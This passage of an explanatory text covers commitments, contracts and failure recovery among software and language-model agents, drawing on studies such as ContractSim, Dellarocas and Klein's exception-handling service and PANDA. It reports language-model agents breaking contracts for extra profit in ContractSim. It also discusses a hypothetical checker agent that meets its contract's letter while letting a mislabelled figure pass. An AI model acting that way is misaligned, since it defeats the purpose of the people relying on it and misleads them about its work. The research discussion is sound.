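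Van Dyne compared three rules. In the baseline, agents kept every commitment to another agent. Under unilateral withdrawal, an agent dropped a commitment when a more valuable task conflicted with it, and notified the agent affected. Under negotiated withdrawal, an agent first asked the one affected, which reassessed the commitment using its latest information and either agreed or argued for keeping it. The agent that asked made the final decision, and withdrew if no answer came in time. Agents were more reluctant to drop a commitment if the task was about to start, if many agents would be affected, or if the other agent had proved reliable.

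She tested each rule with every combination of 4, 6, 8 or 12 agents, one to three targets, and three target speeds. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of rule had no effect. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

| Measure | Unilateral against baseline | Negotiated against baseline | Negotiated against unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
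| Planned measurements | Higher, p = 0.19 | Higher, p < 0.001 | Higher, p < 0.01 |
| Three or more measurements within two seconds | Higher, p < 0.001 | Higher, p < 0.001 | Higher, p = 0.16 |
| Total measurements | Higher, p < 0.001 | Higher, p < 0.001 | Higher, p = 0.16 |
| Tracking error | Slightly lower, p = 0.49 | Slightly lower, p = 0.30 | Slightly lower, p = 0.31 |

When agents could withdraw, the tracking software got more data, but its tracking didn't improve significantly. Van Dyne had decided not to use tracking error as her main measure because the software came from outside the project and was unreliable. She concluded that withdrawal improved overall performance. Her results support that for the amount of data, but not for the tracking accuracy the data was meant to improve. When there were several targets, agents that could withdraw divided their measurements among them slightly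 less evenly, though this difference wasn't significant either.

In one case, negotiation changed an agent's decision. The agent received a request that it valued at 6.387, slightly more than the 6.309 it assigned to the work already in its schedule. Under the unilateral rule, it would have switched. Instead, it asked the agent that was relying on the existing commitment, whose newer information raised the commitment's value to 8.907. The first agent kept the commitment and refused the new request.

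In Van Dyne's study, negotiating a withdrawal rarely led to a different result from withdrawing unilaterally, because the other agent nearly always agreed. The software predicted that targets would travel in straight lines, but they moved in ovals, so many commitments had lost their value by the time an agent wanted to drop them. Many negotiations also timed out because all messages had to pass through the radar simulator, which caused a bottleneck. Van Dyne suggested testing negotiation where predictions are more reliable. Her study left out agents that could not do what they had promised, since they have no decision to negotiate.

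### Meeting the terms and defeating the purpose

A penalty for withdrawal doesn't help when an agent stays and does everything the contract states, but leaves the manager with nothing useful. The checker in the flood report agreed to compare each figure in the draft with its source. Suppose the writer has taken the cost of one severe flood and called it the average annual cost. The figure matches its source, so the checker fulfills its contract by reporting no mismatches, and the council publishes a false claim.

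Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete if it leaves unsettled what the parties should do in some situations. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a complete contract as one that would match the agent's behaviour to the principal's objectives in every possible state of the world. Such a contract is impossible for AI systems because nobody can list every situation and human values are hard to translate into a formal objective.

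Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, give incompleteness a precise form. They treat a contract as a test C that any course of events either passes or fails. The parties' strategies comply if, taken together, they have a high enough probability of passing:

P(C is satisfied) ≥ 1 − ε

A contract can be incomplete because many strategies pass its test, including some that one party would never have wanted. It can also be incomplete because something unforeseen makes the test impossible to pass. Leveled commitment helps in the second case, because the agent can pay a penalty and leave. It doesn't help with the checker, which has passed the test and so owes no penalty.

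### Whether unstated norms can fill the gaps

People routinely manage with incomplete contracts. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that they can do so because law and culture supply implied terms where the text has none. A human checker would probably mention the mislabelled figure, knowing that clients pay for checking because they don't want to publish false claims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that, since nobody can write a complete specification, researchers should work on AI systems that can connect an incomplete contract to the norms around it, as people do.

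For this to work between two agents, the contractor has to recognise the implied term and act on it even when that is inconvenient. Language models seem well equipped to recognise such terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, compares a contract to a radio signal with enough redundancy for a listener to restore what was lost, and concludes that machines do this extremely well for contracts written by people. Its conclusion is more tentative for contracts written by machines, because there may have been no intention behind the words to recover. If the writer agent asked for "official" estimates without deciding whether a regional water board counts, the searcher can't settle the question by rereading the message. The searcher could ask what the council would want, but the council may never have seen the request.

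The evidence on whether agents act on norms is discouraging. Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks. Prices change, food spoils, and some deliveries are lost. Each side has private information, such as the customer's budget or the supplier's knowledge of its likely losses. Nothing enforces the contract automatically, so the agents can choose to break it.

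When uncertainty was low, language-model agents negotiated contracts that they could fulfil and that benefited both sides. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached a mutually beneficial contract, and a simple negotiating program did better than the models. Unless prompted, the agents also failed to add contingency clauses that could have improved the contracts, so they tended to leave gaps when uncertainty was high, which is when gaps matter most.

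The agents then broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. They broke them for extra profit, and making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't stop them. When Sajja and colleagues instructed the agents not to defect, or described institutional incentives against it, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned considerably less.

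This weakens the hope that norms will fill the gaps, because the agents broke terms the contract stated. An agent that ignores a written obligation when doing so benefits it is unlikely to honour an unwritten one. But the large effect of the prompts suggests that the agents could comply but had not treated keeping the agreement as part of their task. ContractSim pairs a buyer with a seller, so the rates may be different for agents that work for the same principal.

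*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts that self-interested language-model agents negotiate for themselves, ranging from formal to natural language. The agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings. A norm of fair dealing would be especially useful in those settings if one side has less power to insist on written protection.

### Who feels the penalty

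The penalty calculations in this section all assume that the agent counts the penalty as a loss. If the contractor with the rival job ignores the penalty of 3, it compares 9 with 4 and leaves, and it would do the same if the penalty were 8. *Agent Contracts* (2026) raises the more basic problem that sanctions on a language-model agent itself do not apply, because such agents usually exist for one task and are then discarded. The paper's proposed framework automatically stops an agent that breaks a limit, such as its budget. This can contain the damage, but it doesn't compensate the manager for work the agent never delivered.

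One reply is that the penalty can fall on the principal, which does last and has money to lose. The agent then needs only to behave as if it cared. ContractSim offers some support, since agents that had been breaking contracts mostly kept them when their prompts told them to or gave them incentives. But whoever deploys the agent writes its prompt, and a principal that never has to pay the penalty has little reason to include such instructions. Sajja and colleagues therefore suggest that trustworthy contracting may require institutions that reward developers for building cooperative agents.

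Reputation can hurt a principal without any formal penalty, because managers avoid agents that have let others down. This requires managers to know whose record to check. *Generative Gap Filling* cites Salib and Goldstein's distinction between "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's actions to a human principal, and "thick" identification, which treats the agent itself as a lasting entity. Thin identification is enough to bill the principal, but tracking one agent's reliability requires something closer to thick identification. That agent's record may also reveal little about the next agent if the principal has changed the model or the prompt.

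Managers can also exclude agents with bad records, as Dellarocas and Klein proposed for bidders that make false claims. Exclusion depends on certified identities, as it does in their design. It doesn't deter an agent that was going to be discarded anyway, but it protects managers from hiring that agent again.

A deposit protects the manager against a contractor that disappears without paying. The contractor's principal hands over 8 before the work starts and gets it back on completion, so the manager doesn't have to find anyone afterwards. However, honest contractors have money tied up in every open contract, which may keep small contractors out. Someone must also decide when to return the deposit, and can judge only by the contract's terms, so the checker that returned an empty list would get its money back.

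## How one broken contract spreads through a task tree

A manager that holds a deposit gets some compensation when its contractor disappears, but it still has to notice and find a replacement. The failure can also affect other agents, because contractors often split their subtasks and hand the parts to contractors of their own, which creates a task tree. If an agent in the middle of the tree crashes, the agent above it waits for a result that will never come, and the agents below it keep working on results that nobody will collect.

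### One crash, minute by minute

This example uses a tree of 15 agents, with one at the top, two on the second level, four on the third and eight at the bottom. Every manager has two contractors. Each agent at the bottom works for ten minutes. Every other agent waits for both its contractors' results and then spends ten minutes combining them. If nothing goes wrong, the bottom level finishes at minute 10, the third at minute 20, the second at minute 30 and the top at minute 40. Each agent has promised its result for exactly the minute its level is due to finish. For simplicity, the example assumes that a manager can always replace a contractor immediately.

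At minute 5, an agent on the third level, X, crashes. M is its manager on the second level, and T is the agent at the top. Dellarocas and Klein describe three immediate consequences of such a crash in a contract net:

- M won't get the result it expects. X owed it nothing until minute 20, so M has no reason yet to suspect a problem.
- X's two contractors are now working on orphaned tasks, subtasks that have lost their purpose because the agent that wanted the results is gone. A termination message would free them for other work, but it would have to come from X.
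- The matchmaker, the directory in which managers look up contractors, still lists X, so managers elsewhere in the system keep sending it announcements.

The standard remedy is timeout and retry, in which a manager announces a subtask again if the result hasn't arrived by the promised time. M does this at minute 20. X's replacement hires two contractors to redo the work that X's original contractors finished at minute 10. The replacement delivers at minute 40, so M could finish at minute 50.

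But M promised its result for minute 30. When that time passes, T can't tell whether M is late or has failed, so it follows the same rule and gives M's task to a new agent. The new agent needs six contractors and 30 minutes, so T gets its result at minute 60 and finishes at minute 70. If T had waited for M, it would have finished at minute 60. M never failed, but its work and the work its other contractor delivered on time are now useless, like the work of X's contractors.

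This chain of expired deadlines and restarts is a cascading timeout, which Dellarocas and Klein call "unzippering". The table shows how much of the delay comes from the crash and how much from the response to it.

| What happens after X crashes at minute 5 | T finishes at minute |
|---|---|
| M learns at once, and X's replacement uses the orphaned results | 40 |
| M learns at once, X's replacement starts from nothing, and T waits | 45 |
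| M learns at minute 20, X's replacement starts from nothing, and T waits | 60 |
| M learns at minute 20, and T restarts M's whole branch at minute 30 | 70 |
| As above, but T's principal restarts the whole tree at minute 40 | 80 |

Longer deadlines would stop the cascade, but they have to grow quickly from level to level. To survive one failure, a manager must allow for a full wait, then a full wait for the replacement, then its own ten minutes. If D(n) is the deadline for an agent whose branch has n levels, then

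D(n) = 2 × D(n − 1) + 10

With D(1) = 10, the deadlines are 10, 30, 70 and 150 minutes. The top agent would have to promise a result within 150 minutes for work that normally takes 40. If M itself crashed, T would not notice until minute 70.

M could do better by warning T at minute 20, when it is already clear to M that it can't deliver by minute 30. T could then decide to wait. This requires a convention for reporting delays, which timeout and retry doesn't include.

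A task can go wrong even when no agent crashes if its subtasks are allowed more time than the task has left. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Kimi Code, a language-model programming agent that can delegate work to copies of itself. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 of the tool's commands among 20 copies and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they could take up to two hours, although less than 23 minutes remained.

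Two contractors reported back by minute 27. The other 18 were still running when time ran out, though five of them had written code to the shared workspace. The main agent never got to check that code, fill the gaps or test the whole program. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

### The odds for fifteen agents

Even reliable agents make an unreliable tree if every one of them has to succeed. If each of the 15 agents succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole tree succeeds with probability p¹⁵. This is 0.86 for p = 0.99 but only 0.46 for p = 0.95, at which point the tree fails more often than not.

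Letting each agent retry once raises the chance that all 15 succeed from 0.46 to 0.96, because an agent with a 5% chance of failing has a 0.25% chance of failing twice.

This improvement depends on two conditions. The manager must detect the failure, because it won't retry a subtask that it believes is finished. The second attempt must also be independent of the first, because a replacement can't succeed if the cause of the original failure stops it too. Let c be the share of failures for which both conditions hold. Each agent's chance of success is then

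p + (1 − p) × c × p

| Each agent's chance of success on one attempt | Retry | Chance that all 15 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | None | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | One, with c = 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | One, with c = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | One, with c = 0 | 0.46 |

A crash is easier to detect than a wrong result, because after a crash no result arrives. A manager that accepts results without checking them has a c of zero for wrong ones. The original contractor and its replacement don't fail independently if they need the same offline archive or run on the same model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that too little diversity among the agents that receive tasks makes their failures more correlated and could lead to cascading disruption.

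The calculation also counts a retry as a success no matter how late it comes. In the 15-agent example, X's replacement does its job perfectly but delivers after T has already restarted the branch.

### Dellarocas and Klein's simulation

Dellarocas and Klein compared two kinds of agent to find out how much of this damage a system could avoid if agents didn't have to handle crashes themselves. "Survivalists" use timeout and retry. "Citizens" leave crashes to a central exception-handling service, much as people follow fairly simple rules in daily life and leave emergencies to the police or disaster relief agencies.

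When a manager awards a task to a citizen, the service starts asking the contractor at regular intervals whether it is alive. It keeps doing so until the contractor delivers or dies. After a death, the service takes up to three steps:

1. It has the matchmaker remove the dead agent from its list.
2. It tells the dead agent's manager to announce the task again immediately.
3. If the dead agent had contractors, the service creates a proxy, an agent that tries to find a new manager for their results.

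The proxy waits for an agent to announce the same subtasks, then bids for them. It accounts for the time already spent on the work, so it can promise an earlier result than a contractor starting afresh. In the 15-agent example, X's replacement would announce its two subtasks at minute 5, and the proxy could offer both results by minute 10. This works only if the replacement splits the task as X did. Dellarocas and Klein think it may be better to cancel the orphaned tasks when there is no standard way of splitting tasks or when results go out of date quickly.

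The service must track which agent is working for which, either by monitoring messages or by consulting a "contract notary", an agent that records every contract. The citizens need to do little more than answer "are you alive?" messages and obey instructions to cancel and reannounce a task.

The simulation had several dozen agents, each on its own computer in a reliable network. Three top-level managers repeatedly announced a task, waited for the result and paused for a random time before starting again. The full tasks required the same four-level tree of 15 agents as the example above, but Dellarocas and Klein also report results for two- and three-level trees. Any contractor could do any subtask, but only one at a time, and managers always chose the bidder that promised the fastest result.

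The four test configurations combined short or long tasks with abundant (50) or scarce (16) contractors. A full task tree needs 14 contractors, so three running at once need 42. The scarce configurations could supply only one full tree at a time.

The task durations in the paper's table of configurations don't match the labels. The table lists 1,000 cycles for both configurations with abundant contractors and 10,000 for both with scarce ones, regardless of whether they are labeled as having short or long tasks. Two entries were probably swapped, because the formula for agent deaths makes long tasks ten times as long as short ones. The labels are more reliable than the listed durations, since the discussion of the results uses the labels.

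Only contractors died. Dellarocas and Klein drew each one's lifespan at random from a uniform distribution, with a probability they give as

1 / (100 × short task duration) = 1 / (10 × long task duration)

This gives a new contractor about a 1% chance of dying during a short task and about a 10% chance during a long one. A full tree has 14 contractors below its top-level manager. If each only had to survive its own processing time, the probability that all 14 survived would be about 0.87 for short tasks and 0.23 for long ones. The actual probabilities were lower because agents higher in the tree also had to survive the wait for results from below. Each agent that died was replaced by a new one with the same skills but a different identity, so the number of contractors stayed constant.

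### When the service helped, and when it didn't

The table shows mean completion times for trees with four levels, as percentages of the mean times in a simulation without failures.

| Configuration | Timeout and retry | Exception-handling service |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, abundant contractors | Clearly slower than with the service | Less than 101% |
| Short tasks, scarce contractors | Slightly faster than with the service, especially in two-level trees | Slightly slower, with the gap closing in deeper trees |
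| Long tasks, abundant contractors | About 691% | About 216% |
| Long tasks, scarce contractors | About 618% | About 162% |

With long tasks, survivalists took six to seven times as long as they would have without failures. Dellarocas and Klein estimate that a single cascading timeout roughly doubles the completion time, and a long task tree was likely to suffer several deaths, each of which could set off a cascade. Citizens avoided these cascades because their managers announced a task again only when a contractor had actually died. They also learned of deaths sooner and could use the orphaned results.

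The survivalists did better with short tasks and scarce contractors, which surprised Dellarocas and Klein. Short tasks lasted only about twice as long as the interval between the service's checks, so early detection saved little time. It also made managers announce their failed tasks sooner, which increased competition for contractors that were already overloaded. Survivalists noticed the deaths later, so they put less pressure on the few contractors available. In deeper trees, the service made up for this disadvantage by finding new managers for orphaned results.

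The service also shortened the longest completion time for citizens in all four configurations, including the one where their average was slightly worse. Dellarocas and Klein argue that consistency is as important as efficiency in most environments, because a system that is usually fast but occasionally very slow will make some users extremely unhappy.

The paper describes one simulation run for each combination of configuration and agent type and reports no significance tests. The differences for long tasks are too large for this to matter much, but the survivalists' small advantage in the scarce configuration could be partly due to chance.

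Citizens had faster detection, a way to save orphaned work, and managers that didn't restart tasks merely because they were late. The experiment also doesn't show how much each of these contributed. In the 15-agent example, T would save ten minutes by waiting for M, even without the service. A fairer experiment would have compared the service with survivalists that checked whether their contractors were alive before announcing a task again.

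### Failures the service did not face

The simulation favoured the service in several ways. The network never lost a message, so an agent that didn't answer was certainly dead. On a real network, a running agent's reply might be lost or delayed, and the service could replace a healthy contractor. Every agent could do every task, so replacements were easy to find. All tasks also had the same structure, which the proxy requires.

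No agent returned a wrong result or lied about its abilities. The service would not have noticed a wrong result, because it stopped checking on a contractor once a result arrived. A contractor that was running but stuck would have been worse for citizens than for survivalists, because it would keep answering that it was alive, and a citizen managing it had no deadline of its own and would keep waiting.

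A companion paper, *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Klein and Dellarocas, 2000), sets out a much larger design that treats every failure as a broken commitment. To find the possible failures, Klein and Dellarocas list all the roles in a system, including the network and the matchmaker, write down what each role needs from the others, and ask how each commitment could be broken. For example, every agent relies on the network to deliver the right message to the right place at the right time, so a message can arrive garbled, go astray or come at the wrong time.

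Klein and Dellarocas found 17 commitments between agents in the contract net alone. One is that managers should announce only legitimate tasks. If T replaced M, and M kept looking for contractors to produce a result that T no longer wanted, M would break this commitment.

In this design, each agent has a "sentinel", a monitoring agent that handles its communication with the rest of the system. Sentinels can also prevent some failures. A contractor's sentinel attaches the contractor's reliability record to each bid, and the manager's sentinel removes bids from unreliable agents before they reach the manager. This filtering could worsen a shortage of contractors, so Klein and Dellarocas suggest that the filter might take the supply of contractors into account. They had tested only a simplified part of the design, and only for agent death.

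Two of the problems they leave open matter especially for task trees, and one is diagnosing why a task is late. If the contractor has died, a new one can take over. If the message with the result was lost, the original contractor only has to send it again. If the contractor can't find anyone with the skills to do part of the work, a new contractor would run into the same shortage. The service could work through a list of known causes, but someone has to compile that list in advance. It could instead reason from a model of how the agents behave, but such a model may not be available when the agents come from independent developers.

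The service itself can also fail. Klein and Dellarocas propose that every sentinel have another sentinel watching it, with the contract notary recording who watches whom, so that a replacement can take over. They also note that the notary and similar services are essentially databases, which designers can copy onto several machines by well-known methods. These ideas come from a preliminary analysis, and the experiment does not show what would happen to citizens if the service stopped. Their managers would have no way to discover a death, whereas a survivalist would at least notice the missed deadline.

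### Who should repair the damage?

Dellarocas and Klein argue more broadly against building repair into each agent. Developers would have to anticipate every failure an agent might meet, and changing the rules could require several developers to coordinate. Some repairs also need knowledge or authority that an ordinary agent lacks. For example, M doesn't know which tasks X handed on, and a contractor has little reason to obey an unknown agent's order to stop work.

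Other researchers argue that this responsibility can't be handed over completely. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) applies the "end-to-end principle" to agents. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark stated this principle for computer systems in general in 1984. For agents, it means that only the agents, not the infrastructure connecting them, can fully and correctly implement a protocol.

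*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a seller that has shipped goods and is waiting for payment. The payment may be delayed, or the buyer may never have sent it. The seller can't tell which, and would still have to decide what to do even if the network were more reliable. The toolsuite includes Mandrake, a programming model in which developers write rules for each agent to follow when an expected message doesn't arrive.

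The example only partly weakens the case for a central service. A service that monitors messages could report whether the buyer had sent a payment, which the seller can't find out alone, and whether the buyer was still running. But it would have no information about how long the seller can wait or whether the seller would accept partial payment. Similarly, a service in the task tree can report to T that M is running and waiting for X's replacement, but T has to judge whether a result at minute 50 is still useful.

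Dellarocas and Klein accept that agents sometimes handle a failure better themselves, such as when a contractor refuses an award because its bid has expired. Klein and Dellarocas suggest that agents might state in a contract which failures they will handle and which they leave to the service. Otherwise, agents and the service could work against each other. For example, if T restarted M's branch after a timeout while the service was finding M a replacement for X, T and the service would compete for the same contractors.

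### Crash recovery among language-model agents

Current agents don't always have either kind of repair. Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which the coding agents Kimi Code, Codex and Claude Code could hand parts of a task to contractors. They found 804 instances of coordination failure in 650 of the runs. In 42 instances, no agent took over after a failure. In another 25, an agent retried without a saved checkpoint. In 12, the main agent waited blindly for a timeout, as in the seqtk run, and in 13 it left a completed result unused.

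Together these make up about 11% of the instances. Contractors interfering with each other's files accounted for 213 instances, or 26.5%. The count doesn't show how often another agent successfully took over after a contractor failed, so the low share for failed recovery doesn't mean that recovery works well.

Agents can also share the work of detecting crashes among themselves, without a central service. Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, present a system in which each agent periodically contacts another to check that it is running. If it gets no reply, it asks several other agents to try. If they get no reply either, it declares the agent dead after a timeout and informs the rest of the system. An agent that learns of its own removal can announce that it is still there. If T is the interval between checks and no messages are lost, the expected time to detect a crash is

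T × e / (e − 1) ≈ 1.58 T

PANDA then replaces only the agent that failed and keeps the subtasks that others have completed. To guard against duplicate work when agents are arranged in a chain, each agent tells the one before it when it has finished and passed the task on. If the earlier agent detects a crash before it receives that message, it gives the task to a replacement with a new version number. If the original agent was only slow, the other agents can recognise its older version number and stop it.

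Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that require information from two Wikipedia pages, using ten agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. They crashed at least one agent during every task. PANDA produced an answer every time, while three other systems, Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents, never did. Internet of Agents took more than 100 seconds to fail because it detected a crash only when the subtask timed out. The other two failed within about 16 seconds.

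As in Noack and colleagues' experiment, the zeros result from the test's design. Every task included a crash, so the zeros don't show how often these systems would fail in normal use. PANDA's perfect score counts any answer, right or wrong. When all agents had access to the full set of pages, PANDA's answers scored 68 to 72% on a measure that gives credit for partly correct wording, compared with 74 to 79% in the test without crashes.

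In a further test, one agent kept running but always returned an unrelated search result. PANDA could replace that agent too, and it answered between 58.5 and 69.5% of the questions exactly right, nearly as many as without the fault. Internet of Agents' score fell from 72.5 to 24.5%. But an unrelated search result is easy to recognise as a mistake. The newspaper estimates in the flood report were on the right subject and in the right form, so a manager would have had no obvious reason to replace the searcher that supplied them.

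## What agents assume from a role, and how the assumptions diverge

Under the contracts, the writer of the flood report could at least have compared the newspaper estimates with its own request for official ones. When the agents have only role descriptions, the writer makes no request and can compare the estimates only with its own idea of what a searcher does, which the searcher may not share.

### Four meanings of "expect"

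Suppose the council orders a flood report every year, and the same three agents have already produced four of them. When the checker joined, it told the writer that it would check every draft. The fifth draft appears in the folder, and the checker does nothing. The writer had expected a check, which could mean any of four things:

- It predicted that the checker would check the draft, because the checker always had.
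- It believed that the checker intended to.
- It held that the checker owed it a check, because of what the checker had said on joining.
- It held that the checker's position required a check, whoever filled that position.

These assumptions are usually true together, so an agent can treat them as one belief until something goes wrong. The table shows which remain true under three possible reasons for stopping.

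| What the writer holds | The checker can't open the documents | The checker prefers another job | The council has made the checker a translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will check the draft | False | False | False |
| It intends to | True | False | False |
| It owes the writer a check | True | True | True, until it cancels or the writer releases it |
| Its position requires a check | True | True | False |

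The prediction fails in every case, so its failure doesn't help the writer choose a response. If the checker still intends to check, someone only needs to restore its access to the documents. If it has lost interest, the writer can remind it of its promise. If it has become a translator, the council has to find a new checker.

Intentions are the hardest of the four to verify. Torroni, Chesani and colleagues note in *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations* that organisational models often have to allow for agents whose internal structure is unknown and whose goals differ. In Singh's account, a commitment doesn't depend on intentions. If a friend promises a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, the friend has broken a commitment, even if the reason was an emergency. An agent can also be committed to something it doesn't intend to deliver in full. An airline that sells 120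 tickets for 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of seating them all.

### When an expectation becomes a debt

Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about what creates such a debt. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) defines social commitment by the agents' mental states. One agent leaves a goal to another, and the other adopts it. According to Singh, Castelfranchi also requires the creditor to accept the commitment before it exists, because otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming someone, which would be a threat.

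Singh thinks a debtor can create a commitment without the creditor's acceptance. For example, a merchant's offer is valid while the customer is still silently considering it, and the customer can take it up without first accepting that the commitment exists. If a commitment began only on acceptance, the theory would have no term for the merchant's earlier obligation to honour a yes. A creditor that doesn't want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. Where acceptance matters, Singh can make one agent's commitment conditional on the other's, so that a seller must send goods only if the buyer has committed to pay for them.

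In Singh's account, a commitment must trace back to something communicated by the agent that owes it, whereas a designer can simply impose an obligation. A checker that has never told anyone it will check drafts has therefore made no commitment to the writer, even if its role obliges it to check them.

In *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues describe how silence might close this gap. If agents can see what others expect of them and say nothing, their silence can confirm the expectation and create a tacit agreement. This works only where everyone interprets silence that way. In the contract net, a silent node may be busy, ineligible or uninterested, and a checker's silence is no easier to interpret.

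The two also disagree about how a commitment ends. Singh lets a debtor cancel at will and leaves the consequences to the surrounding organisation. A marketplace might excuse a merchant that refunds its customer after a tsunami destroys the factory, but expel one that cancels to sell at a higher price. The merchant announces the cancellation in both cases, but a checker that stops checking without saying so has not cancelled its commitment, and the organisation may not know there is anything to judge.

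### What an organisational model attaches to a role

Designers can specify a role in far more detail than a one-line description gives. In 2002, Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced MOISE+, which describes an organisation of agents in three parts.

The structural part lists the roles and groups and limits how many agents can hold each role. It also defines links between roles, which determine who may communicate with whom and who has authority over whom. The functional part breaks a collective goal into subgoals, which agents pursue in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. It bundles these into "missions", each with a minimum and maximum number of agents. The last part, called deontic because it concerns duties, connects roles to missions through permissions and obligations. For the flood report, an obligation might be

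obl(checker, m, t)

where m is the mission of checking the draft and t is the period in which the obligation applies. An agent in the role of checker ought to commit to m during t.

The role obliges its holder to commit to the mission, so holding the role and taking on the work are separate steps. This makes some failures visible early. If the draft is ready and fewer agents than the minimum have committed to mission m, another agent can see the gap before any work is late.

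But the obligation leaves three things open about this draft. If two agents are checkers and the mission needs only one, the obligation doesn't determine which should commit. The period t determines when the duty applies but doesn't set a deadline for finishing the check, though later versions let designers give a goal a time limit. A communication link allows the checker to message the writer, but doesn't oblige the checker to report that it has stopped.

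Research on commitments had similarly neglected time, as Chesani, Mello and colleagues observed in *Monitoring Time-Aware Commitments Within Agent-Based Simulation Environments* (2011). They added time-related steps and compensation to the life cycle of a commitment so that a monitor could track the commitment while the agents were running.

A role is useful because it covers drafts that nobody has planned yet. If a designer named an agent, a deadline and a recipient for every draft, the result would be a set of contracts. Detail also adds work. In Singh's example, a merchant that commits to supplying the oldest cello string in stock has to track the age of every string, and the customer still can't tell whether it complied. Most role descriptions are therefore much less detailed than a contract, including role prompts, the instructions that give a language-model agent its part in a team.

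### How two well-behaved agents come to disagree

Agents can disagree about who owes what even if they have stated everything and interpret each message in the same way. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, show how this happens when messages cross. They write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

which means that the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. A bookseller called Bookie offers Alice a copy of *Beating the Odds* for $12, which creates the commitment

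C(Bookie, Alice, $12, *Beating the Odds*)

Suppose each agent follows the obvious rules that an offer creates the commitment and a rejection or cancellation removes it. In the table, each agent's order includes the messages it sends and receives.

| What happens | Order for Alice | Order for Bookie | Alice concludes | Bookie concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookie repeats the offer after receiving a rejection | Offer, rejection, offer | Offer, rejection, offer | The offer stands | The offer stands |
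| The repeated offer crosses the rejection | Offer, rejection, offer | Offer, offer, rejection | The offer stands | Alice has rejected it |
| A cancellation crosses the payment | Offer, payment, cancellation | Offer, cancellation, payment | Bookie owes her the book | The payment came too late |
| The first offer crosses a rejection | Rejection, offer | Offer, rejection | The offer stands | Alice has rejected it |

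Alice sees the same messages in the same order in the first two cases, so she can't tell whether Bookie agrees with her. The last case looks absurd because Alice rejects an offer she hasn't received. Chopra and Singh compare it to getting a group reply before the original email, which can happen when messages among several parties take different routes.

The agents could prevent such disagreements by waiting for each other to acknowledge every change. Chopra and Singh reject this because an agent would then need the other's approval to cancel its own commitment. They propose five rules instead:

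- An offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. A stronger commitment promises at least as much on terms that are no harder to meet.
- A rejection or cancellation also removes all weaker commitments, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
- After a rejection or cancellation, agents treat the commitment as if it had already been made, so an offer that arrives late has no effect.
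- A creditor that learns that the antecedent holds must tell the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the consequent holds must tell the creditor. If Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake when the sky is clear, Bob must tell her that it is clear, because she may be in a basement.
- The agents agree in advance whether a cancellation or a payment wins if the two cross.

When the repeated offer crosses the rejection, these rules lead both agents to conclude that there is no offer. Alice has already seen the offer, so the repeat doesn't revive it for her, and Bookie considers it dead once he receives her rejection. The drawback is that Bookie can't revive the offer by repeating it even when no messages cross. He has to label it as a new deal or improve it, for example by adding a second book at the same price.

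If payment has priority over cancellation, Bookie must respond to the late $12 payment by committing to deliver the book. If cancellation has priority, Alice must release him. The priority rule determines whether he owes her the book, but they would need a further commitment to determine whether he owes her a refund. Either agent can also exploit the rule. For example, Alice could pay after reading the cancellation and claim that the messages had crossed. Chopra and Singh leave this problem of trust aside.

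Agents that follow these rules provably stay aligned if the network delivers every message and keeps messages from one agent to another in the order they were sent. The proof also assumes that an agent observes only what it sends or receives, with events in the outside world counted as messages from the environment. It covers only moments when no messages are in transit and every agent has sent all required notifications, because before then one agent may know something that another will soon learn.

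The proof requires reliable delivery. If the network loses Bookie's cancellation, Alice goes on relying on an offer that he has withdrawn. The proof also doesn't cover agents that understand the same message differently, which Chopra and Singh treat as a separate problem. It applies even less to role expectations, because often no agent has sent a message.

### Gaps, duplicates and outdated expectations

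The simplest failure of relying on roles is that nobody does the work. For example, two checkers may each leave a draft to the other. Both understand what a checker does, but each assumes the other is responsible for this draft.

Agents can also do the same work twice, even if they are aligned in Chopra and Singh's sense. Suppose Bookie delegates his commitment to Charlie, who tells Alice that he will supply the book. In Chopra and Singh's basic form of delegation, Bookie remains committed. Alice pays and tells both of them that she has, and Bookie delivers. Alice now considers both commitments fulfilled, but no rule requires anyone to tell Charlie about the delivery, so he may send a second copy. Alignment requires only that the debtor recognise every commitment the creditor relies on. Chopra and Singh regard the reverse case, in which only the debtor believes in the commitment, as harmless,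 but in a team with limited time, an agent may spend an hour on work that nobody needs.

Agents can also interpret the same role differently, just as they can interpret a price quote differently. In Singh's examples, a stock quote is only the last known price, while a quote that commits the seller may hold for 30 days for business supplies but only a minute for an airline ticket. Similarly, a checker may think its job is to compare a draft's figures with the sources, while the writer thinks it includes making sure that the sources are official. The writer may then skip that step, believing the checker will do it.

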